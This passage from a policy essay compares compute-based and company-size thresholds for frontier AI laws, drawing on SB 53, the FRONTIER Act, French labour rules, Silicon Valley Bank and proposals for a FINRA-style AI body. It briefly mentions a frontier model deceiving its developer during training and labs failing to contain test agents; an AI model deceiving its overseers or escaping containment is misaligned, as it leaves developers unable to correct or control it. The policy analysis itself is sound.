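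A late discovery is harder to remedy when a model's weights are open, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing a model's weights as an example of a substantial modification. The developer must publish a new transparency report if the modification calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, but it can publish the report at the same time as the weights.

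The LessWrong post proposes a waiting period modelled on American merger law, which requires companies to notify the government and wait 30 days before completing a large merger. The wait would give officials time to test a model before its release became permanent. The rule would not cover models below the compute threshold unless the law set a lower one for open-weight releases.

### Non-profit and state-funded groups

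A company-size test can also give strange results for a lab that depends on grants. SB 53 doesn't say whether a donation counts as gross revenue, although American non-profits normally record donations as revenue. Suppose a foundation gives a non-profit lab $700 million in 2027, and the lab trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. If the grant counts, the lab is a large frontier developer in 2028. It loses that status in 2029 if it receives nothing more, even though it still has the model.

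A spending test can also miss a capable lab if a government gives it free time on a national supercomputer. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", so a lab that paid nothing for computing could train a very large model and report only its salaries. Ball's draft statute, which is based on accounting rules, might count the free computing, since accountants can assign a value to donated services. A compute threshold works best for such labs because it counts operations regardless of who paid for them.

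Laws may also exempt public bodies directly. The U.S. House of Representatives text excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk.

This gap currently matters less than the one for SSI. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its models openly, used far fewer than 10^26 operations for its training runs through 2025. The gap could matter more if governments start to fund their own frontier training runs.

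### How far behind the leaders they are

The gap in coverage matters much more if a developer below the thresholds is three months behind the leaders than if it is three years behind. In one early example, DeepSeek published the paper on its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI released its own, o1.

The growth rates for 2026 allow a rough estimate for a developer that stays just below 10^26 operations. Suppose the leaders' largest run uses k times as much compute as the developer's. The leaders' compute grows about fivefold a year, so a model they trained t years ago took 1/5^t as much as their newest one. Efficiency improves about threefold a year, so matching that old model today takes only 1/3^t of what it took then. The developer's lag in years is therefore the value of t that solves this equation:

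15^t = k

If followers improve their efficiency tenfold a year, partly by training on the leaders' answers, the equation becomes 50^t = k. The table uses both rates. It starts from the largest run Epoch AI lists, about 5 × 10^26 operations, and also includes the case of a secret run ten times larger.

| Leaders' largest run | Lag if efficiency improves threefold a year | Lag if efficiency improves tenfold a year |
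|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 operations | 7 months | 5 months |
| 5 × 10^27 operations | 17 months | 12 months |

These figures suggest a lag of five months to a year and a half for a developer that uses its compute as well as other followers do. They can't be used to estimate the lag for a particular model or a particular dangerous ability. The lag behind the leaders' internal models may be longer than a comparison of public models would show, since Axios reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had much more powerful unreleased models.

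SSI's position is harder to estimate because, without a public model or a compute figure, nobody outside the lab can tell whether it is behind the leaders. The lab is secretive and has billions of dollars, so a legislature should worry more about failing to cover it than its lack of public results might suggest.

The lag also shouldn't be the only measure of danger, because a developer's models can improve even as it falls further behind. If the leaders' compute keeps growing fivefold a year and efficiency improves threefold, a developer that never exceeds 10^26 operations falls about seven months further behind each year. After two years, though, it can get as much from 10^26 operations as it could from 9 × 10^26 today.

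### If dangerous abilities spread

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried by the objection that their proposal would miss capable developers than by the risk that companies will split up to avoid it. Dangerous abilities could spread so widely that models well behind the frontier would help many people make or use biological weapons. A threshold of $1 billion in research spending would not cover most developers of those models.

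They reply that regulating the leading companies would still be necessary, even if it were no longer sufficient. Some risks may arise only at the frontier, such as a model deceiving its developer in sophisticated ways during training. Others may be worse at the frontier, where a model might combine knowledge of biological weapons with an unusual ability to act on its own. The government would also still need to understand what the most advanced systems can do.

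This is a convincing reason not to abandon company rules altogether. But most of the objection still holds, because a biological weapon would be just as deadly if the model used to make it was a year old.

The reply is stronger if the leaders' reports give the government time to prepare. Suppose a leading company discovers a dangerous ability in January and describes it in a quarterly report at the end of March. If the best developers not covered by the law are seven months behind, they reach the same ability in August, which leaves the government about four months. If they are seventeen months behind, it has more than a year. If they are only three months behind, the report arrives too late to help much.

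Ball and Ramakrishnan think a separate set of company rules could cover the companies behind the frontier that were building the dangerous systems, if their number were manageable. They don't expect it to stay manageable for long if such abilities were spreading quickly.

After that, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries. Open-weight models make the limits harder to enforce, because someone in a country without them could share a copy of a model with anyone.

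### Ways to cover more developers

A spending test without a revenue requirement is the best way to cover labs like SSI, but it would do little about a company that reaches the same abilities on a small budget.

A regulator could instead designate individual developers. Under American financial law, a council of regulators can already put a company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if its failure could threaten the financial system. An AI agency could similarly designate a developer whose model had shown a dangerous ability in government tests. This would work well for open-weight models, which officials could download and test without the developer's help, but badly for a secret model unless the law also let officials demand access.

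H.R. 9363, a bill that the House Science Committee approved 29 to 0 in the summer of 2026, has a weak version of this idea. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide what counts as "frontier", so could include models that a fixed compute threshold misses. But reporting would be voluntary, so a lab that wanted to stay secret could decline, and the government couldn't use what a lab reported to regulate it.

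Another option is a tier of light duties for every developer above a compute threshold. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act already have one, but they set it at the same 10^26 operations as their heavier duties. A legislature could lower it to 10^25, the figure in the EU's AI Act and Anthropic's 2026 framework, and require only a short registration and incident reports. This would cover more efficient developers and publicly funded labs without burdening them much. The lower threshold would be too broad for requiring audits, because many of the models above it would be harmless. Congress would have to choose the lower figure itself, since the FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise the threshold but not lower it.

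All of these options work only if a government can identify a developer and make it obey. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore recommend investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from people who misuse powerful models. This protection works the same way whether an attacker uses a model from OpenAI, DeepSeek or an unknown group.

They expect frontier models to be among the best tools for this work, so the lag is useful. If a leading company's model can find a weakness in a power grid's software seven months before a freely available model can, engineers have seven months to repair it. Governments would need to give those engineers early access to the best models, and the people who maintain older systems would need enough money and staff to act on the results.

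The June draft would have helped a little with cyber defence by extending until 2035 the legal protections for companies that share information about cyberattacks with each other and the government. The sponsors left the extension out when they turned the frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act.

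## Objections to rules based on company size

Under a law based on revenue, two developers with equally dangerous models can have very different duties. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made this complaint about SB 53 in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). In their view, the bill overlooked "small but malicious models" and imposed heavy costs on developers of powerful but responsible models. Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, similarly argues that the law should be based on a model's dangerous capabilities.

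SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue, so the trade groups overstated their case when they wrote that the law applied to models above the compute threshold only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. The revenue test determines which developers have the more expensive duties, and ability to pay is a legitimate consideration in assigning those duties. A $3 million audit would take 0.6 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million and 10 percent of the revenue of one that earns $30 million.

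A company's limited ability to pay is no reason to exempt it from a cheap duty that could prevent a disaster. The objection to exempting small companies is therefore right about incident reports, which cost little, but much weaker about audits, which cost more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes any useful threshold as a compromise between what policymakers would like to identify and what they can measure. Which compromise is acceptable depends on how much the duty costs.

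A size test also treats careful and careless companies alike. A regulator can correct for this once it has examined them. American bank supervisors rate each bank's condition and management, and banks with poor ratings pay more for deposit insurance. An AI law could similarly use size to decide which developers to examine, then require more frequent tests from those with bad records.

### Size as a measure of reach

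Some harms grow with the number of people who use a company's product. A flaw in a product with 200 million users can affect far more people than the same flaw in one with 20,000. For this reason, the European Union's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to the online platforms and search engines with the most users. The European Commission designates a service as "very large" if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The provider must assess how the service could contribute to harms such as the spread of illegal content, take steps to reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit every year.

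The Commission applies the test to each service, not to the whole company. When it designated the first 19 services in April 2023, it listed Facebook and Instagram separately, although Meta owns both.

Counting users has already led to a lawsuit. Zalando, a German fashion retailer that sells other companies' goods on its website alongside its own, argued that only customers who had seen the other sellers' listings should count. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025, ruling that the European Commission could count all of Zalando's more than 83 million users because the company couldn't show which of them had seen those listings.

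A similar test would suit AI duties that concern reach, such as assessing how a chatbot affects children. It would be a bad test for the risks that frontier laws mostly address, because a single user could misuse a model to build a biological weapon, and a lab's most dangerous model may have no outside users.

### French firms with 49 employees

Another objection, from economists, is that a size threshold works like a tax on growth. A firm just below the threshold has a reason to stay there, even if it could profitably expand. The best-known evidence comes from France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees. A firm of that size must set up a works council, a body that represents its staff, with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll. It must also form a health and safety committee, share profits with its workers and follow costlier procedures for collective dismissals.

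*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used the tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate the cost of rules based on company size. Its main results cover about 200,000 manufacturing firms. Far more French firms reported 49 employees than 50, a pattern not found in the United States.

Their method depends on a regularity called a power law. In most countries, the number of firms with n employees falls smoothly with size, in proportion to n^(−β), where β is a constant. Rules that start at 50 employees disturb this pattern in two ways:

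- Some firms that would have grown a little larger stop at 49. This creates a bulge just below the threshold and a gap just above it.
- If the rules raise the cost of every worker, firms well above the threshold also employ fewer people than they otherwise would. The whole curve above the gap then shifts downwards.

A one-off cost, such as the expense of setting up a committee, would create the bulge and the gap but no downward shift. The size of the shift therefore allowed Garicano and his colleagues to estimate the continuing cost per worker. In their model, the number of firms at each size well above the threshold changes by this factor:

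T = τ^(−(β − 1)/(1 − θ))

Here τ is the factor by which the rules multiply labour costs, and θ measures how quickly output rises as a firm adds workers. The paper's main estimates use 0.8 for θ. If β is 1.8, for illustration, a 2.3 percent increase in labour costs gives T = 1.023^(−4), or about 0.91, which means about 9 percent fewer firms at each of those sizes.

The paper estimated that the cost of the rules was equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour. It put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. The first figure is higher because French minimum wages and union agreements stop pay from falling, so the rules cause unemployment instead.

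The rules may also discourage invention. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen looked at how French firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Firms generally innovated more, but those just below 50 employees responded much less. The paper estimates that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7 percent, lowering annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. The whole effect was on incremental patents. A firm that expects to pay for crossing the threshold has little reason to make a small improvement that would take it just past 50 employees, but a major invention might still be worth the cost.

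### Firms that only appear to stay small

Much of the clustering of French firms at 49 employees may reflect under-reporting. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compared the workforce firms declared on their tax forms with the number of people on their payrolls. The spike at 49 disappeared in the payroll data. The share of firms that under-reported their workforce jumped from about 50 percent to 70 percent around the threshold.

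Firms could underreport their workforce at little risk, because the declared figure didn't affect their taxes and inspectors paid little attention to it. Yet unions and employees often relied on that figure, since it was the only one they could see. The share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from around 25 percent to 60 percent once the declared workforce passed 49.

If many firms with 55 workers ignored the rules, a model that assumes they obeyed will overestimate what the rules cost. In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) also followed firms over time and found signs that the threshold had only limited effects on their performance or growth. Garicano and his colleagues had already tried payroll data and reported similar costs, because their estimate depends mainly on the downward shift rather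 than the spike. The disagreement is unresolved, but 3.4 percent of GDP looks like a high estimate.

American evidence on disclosure rules is closer to the AI case, and it is also mixed. Many rules for listed companies apply once the shares held by outside investors pass a certain value. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) found significant clustering of companies below several such thresholds and estimated the total cost of disclosure and governance rules at 4.1 percent of the median listed company's market value. *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* examined a $75 million threshold and found clustering after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules for larger companies, but the effect was modest and had almost vanished by 2010–2015.

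### Would a frontier lab stay small?

Kairong Xiao points out in a Columbia Business School article that a company will cross a threshold if growing is worth more than the rules cost. For a successful AI lab, growing would nearly always be worth more. Suppose a lab has $490 million in revenue and expects to triple it next year. To stay below SB 53's threshold, it would have to give up about $970 million in sales. If complying took 20 extra employees at $500,000 each, the lab would save only $10 million by staying below. It would also lose customers to rivals and have trouble explaining the decision to investors.

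The effect of a threshold also depends on whether the cost it imposes grows with the firm. The French rules became more expensive with each worker a firm hired. A safety framework costs a developer about the same whether it earns $600 million or $60 billion, so it resembles the one-off cost in the French model, which affects only firms close to the threshold. Those firms would most likely respond by delaying sales. For example, a lab with $495 million in sales by mid-December could put off signing a large contract until January and postpone its heavier duties by a year.

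A law that required licences or continuous inspection would give an AI company more reason to shrink or split than a duty to publish documents does. In 2013, American regulators decided that trouble at GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, could threaten the financial system, and put it under the Federal Reserve's supervision. GE Capital then sold more than half of its assets, and the regulators released it in 2016. Supervision wasn't the only reason for the sales, because General Electric also wanted to concentrate on manufacturing.

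Laws that combine revenue with compute mainly discourage companies from training larger models. A retailer that earns $40 billion a year won't shrink to $500 million to avoid writing a safety framework, but it may decide to stop training its largest model at 9 × 10^25 operations. Crossing SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations would subject it to all of the law's duties at once, while a start-up that crossed the threshold would take on only the basic ones. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing in the heavier duties as a company trains larger models.

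### Do thresholds protect incumbents or their rivals?

Critics often argue that safety rules strengthen the companies already in the lead. These companies can spread the cost over more sales, and lawmakers tend to base the rules on what these companies already do. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the bill would "formalize practices" it and many other frontier developers already followed. Such a law requires little extra work from Anthropic, while a new competitor has to set up the same practices from scratch.

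Ball and Ramakrishnan, who support company thresholds, argue by contrast that a high spending threshold exempts start-ups and so reduces the pressure towards a concentrated market. Ball had earlier warned that a fixed model threshold would eventually cover smaller firms that might be unable to comply. The French model supports the claim that exemptions help small firms. In the version with flexible wages, the 50-employee rules raise small firms' profits by about 7 percent, because wages fall and those firms are exempt, while large firms' profits fall by more than 1 percent.

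A threshold based on company size helps competitors below it and puts those just above it at a disadvantage. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with $510 million in annual revenue spends about 2 percent of it on compliance, while one with $30 billion spends 0.03 percent. The companies just above the threshold may also be the ones most likely to challenge the leaders. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are a sensible response to this problem, since they reserve the most expensive reviews for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years.

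Some large developers have opposed these laws, and some small ones have supported them. Anthropic supported SB 53 and praised its exemption for smaller companies. OpenAI opposed the bill in 2025 but in 2026 asked California to strengthen the law. The California committee's list of supporters also included small AI firms such as Elicit, which makes a research assistant. Many of the registered opponents were business associations, some of which represent large technology companies.

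The three trade groups that signed the letter demanded regulation of "model risk, not developer size". One of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counts Google, Amazon and Meta among its members. If California had dropped the revenue test and given every frontier developer the same duties, those companies' smaller rivals would have been worse off. The argument about risk could still be right, but this is a reason not to treat it as a defence of start-ups.

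Investors have objected more to the duties than to the threshold. After Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged that it made some allowance for start-ups, but warned that regulating how companies develop AI could entrench the largest ones. In New York, the firm helped fund a political group that tried to defeat Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, when he ran for Congress. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another major donor to the group, although OpenAI expressed support for the act when Hochul signed it.

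Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2025 that the fines in the first version of New York's RAISE Act could endanger smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state senate, replied that he had designed the bill not to apply to them. He was right about ordinary start-ups, because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models. But a young lab can spend that much long before it is profitable, and a $10 million fine would hurt it far more than it would hurt Google.

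The arguments over the federal bills were similar. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), the trade group NetChoice said the audits in the June draft could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets. The audits would have applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so few of those entrepreneurs would have run small businesses. The leaders of two unions called the draft a giveaway to "a handful of trillion-dollar companies", mainly because it would have blocked state laws. A different size threshold wouldn't have answered that objection.

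Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act but objects that rich research labs without revenue escape its strictest tier. He wants either high revenue or high spending to be enough to put a company in that tier. This change would treat a rich newcomer like an established company while leaving out start-ups that have neither money nor customers.

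### Regulators who rely on the companies

A regulator that supervises a few companies closely may come to adopt their views. It gets most of its information from them, its staff may hope to work for them later, and it can't easily replace their help. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly accept this objection, writing that the public depends on large developers to find out what frontier AI can do. They expect this to continue even under strict regulation and with many more outside auditors.

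The companies' record is a reason for concern. ARI says each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its safety commitments over the past two years. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them decide most of what to promise. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the example of xAI, which complied by publishing a short, general framework. California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

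Outside auditors can also depend on the companies they audit. Illinois requires large developers to hire outside auditors but lets each developer choose and pay its own. Bullock expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. This pressure could be severe because there are so few potential clients. An auditor with three equally large clients would lose a third of its income if it offended one and that client left.

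King is more optimistic about the FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors. He thinks competition will reward good work, because no developer wants an auditor with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But a developer may also prefer an auditor that is quick and undemanding. The government's power to revoke licences, which King also mentions, is a better safeguard. Congress could go further by having the Commerce Department assign auditors and collect the fees.

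A compute threshold wouldn't solve this problem, because the same few companies train the largest models. But supervising all of a company's conduct brings the regulator closer to the company, and bank supervisors have decades of experience with that kind of relationship.

### Supervising institutions or activities

Financial regulators have a debate similar to the one over whether to regulate AI models or companies. Some prefer to supervise institutions, because a firm can fail from a combination of risks that would each be manageable alone. Others prefer to regulate activities, such as a particular kind of lending, so that everyone who does the same thing follows the same rules.

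American financial policy has moved back and forth between singling out companies and regulating risky activities. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed after the financial crisis, created the council of regulators that later singled out GE Capital. In 2019 the council said it would try to deal with risky activities first and single out companies only if that failed. In 2023 it dropped this order of priority.

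The Dodd-Frank Act required banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets to meet stricter standards for managing risk, undergo stress tests and plan for their own failure. The smaller banks above this threshold complained that they were being regulated like Wall Street giants. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, but allowed the Federal Reserve to keep stricter rules for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve used this power sparingly, and relaxed many of the rules for those banks in 2019.

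### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company had about $51 billion in assets at the end of 2017, so it had only just reached the original threshold when Congress raised it. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold. The company then grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later.

The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The government then protected every depositor because it feared wider damage to the financial system, even though the bank had been below the main threshold for stricter rules.

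In its own review, published in April 2023, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, for failing to handle basic risks. It also found that supervisors had not fully understood the problems as the bank grew, and had done too little about those they did find. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings about its safety, about three times the average for similar banks.

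The review also blamed the looser rules and a change in supervisory policy that had made examiners less assertive. It estimated that under the earlier liquidity rule, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the required easily sold assets in December 2022 and 17 percent short two months later. The shortfall could have forced the bank to act sooner. But Michael Barr, the official who led the review, wrote that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure. A stress test might not have helped either, because the Federal Reserve's harshest scenario for 2022 assumed interest rates would fall.

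Other official reviews put less weight on the change in the law. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, emphasised the bank's risky strategy and its supervisors' failure to press their concerns in time. The Federal Reserve's inspector general also blamed management and found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth.

For AI, the case is some evidence against raising a threshold in response to complaints from companies just above it. It is stronger evidence that bringing a company under the rules isn't enough. Supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses and had legal powers to demand repairs, but they used those powers too slowly. An AI regulator that takes a year to respond to a company's quarterly reports would have the same problem, in an industry that changes faster. The bank tripled in size in two years, whereas Anthropic's annualised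 revenue grew ninefold in 2025.

The bank's size was also a poor guide to how fragile it was. The share of its deposits that were uninsured would have been a better warning, and regulators could calculate it from figures the bank already filed. AI regulators have no comparable measure that they trust. This makes them more tempted to use company size as the trigger for rules, but it also makes relying on size alone more dangerous.

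### A self-regulatory body for AI developers

In 2026 several influential people proposed giving much of the regulatory work to a private body whose members would be the AI companies. They would pattern it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokers must join and fund FINRA.

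*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how quickly the idea spread. Thomas proposed it in April, Google included a version in its policy framework in June, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for such a body in July. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for one that would report to the SEC.

Thomas would make companies the members, but initially only those that maintain a model trained with at least 10^26 operations would have to join. He wants a government agency to control this threshold and eventually replace it with a test of capabilities. The members shouldn't control it, because it determines both who bears the costs and who votes on the rules, and established companies would be tempted to set it in their own favour.

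Several other parts of his design are meant to prevent capture:

- Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three.
- Members would elect the industry governors, so that no company had a seat by right.
- A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones.
- The supervising agency would approve every rule, and could write its own if the body failed to respond to a request.
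- Providers of computing power would pay for the body through a fee, which would reduce its dependence on any one developer.

These protections are useful, but frontier AI has far fewer companies than the securities industry. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and its board has ten industry seats. If an AI body had ten members and five industry seats, half of the companies it regulated would sit on its board at any time. Elections would do little to separate the rule-makers from the companies. An industry veto over independent governors makes this worse, because members could block anyone they expected to be strict.

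Thomas handles one conflict of interest well. The government agency, not the private body, would set the rules for companies that deploy open-weight models. Those models are often the cheapest alternative to the products of the private body's members, so the members shouldn't decide how hard it is to use them.

His argument for a private body is mainly practical. He estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year each, which Congress won't pay civil servants, and he thinks a private body could write rules faster than an agency. He concedes that Congress could in principle give a government regulator the same advantages. It has never done so, but has repeatedly given them to bodies like FINRA.

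### Cato's criticism

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that such a body would remain truly private. When Congress gave stock exchanges wide powers to regulate themselves in 1934, the SEC was supposed to intervene rarely. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, said that the government would keep a shotgun "behind the door". After self-regulation proved inadequate, Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, and the agency gradually took over more of the rules and decisions.

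Under the Constitution, Congress can't simply hand coercive power to a private group, so courts expect a public official to have the final word. In a case brought by Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court concluded that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that could block a model's release would have comparable power over a company's business. Each added layer of government review would make the regulator more accountable but reduce the speed that was the reason for creating it.

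Cato would divide the work among several private bodies. One for cyber risks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set minimum standards and decide which capabilities make a model subject to the system. The private bodies could not impose penalties or keep a developer out of the market unless a government agency had first reviewed the decision.

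Dividing the work by type of risk would bring in more specialised knowledge and give no single body power over the whole industry. It also resembles the activity-based approach in the banking dispute and has the same weakness. If a lab vets its staff badly or can't contain its test agents, the problem affects every kind of risk, and each body might leave it to the others. Cato's plan would need one agency responsible for the company as a whole.
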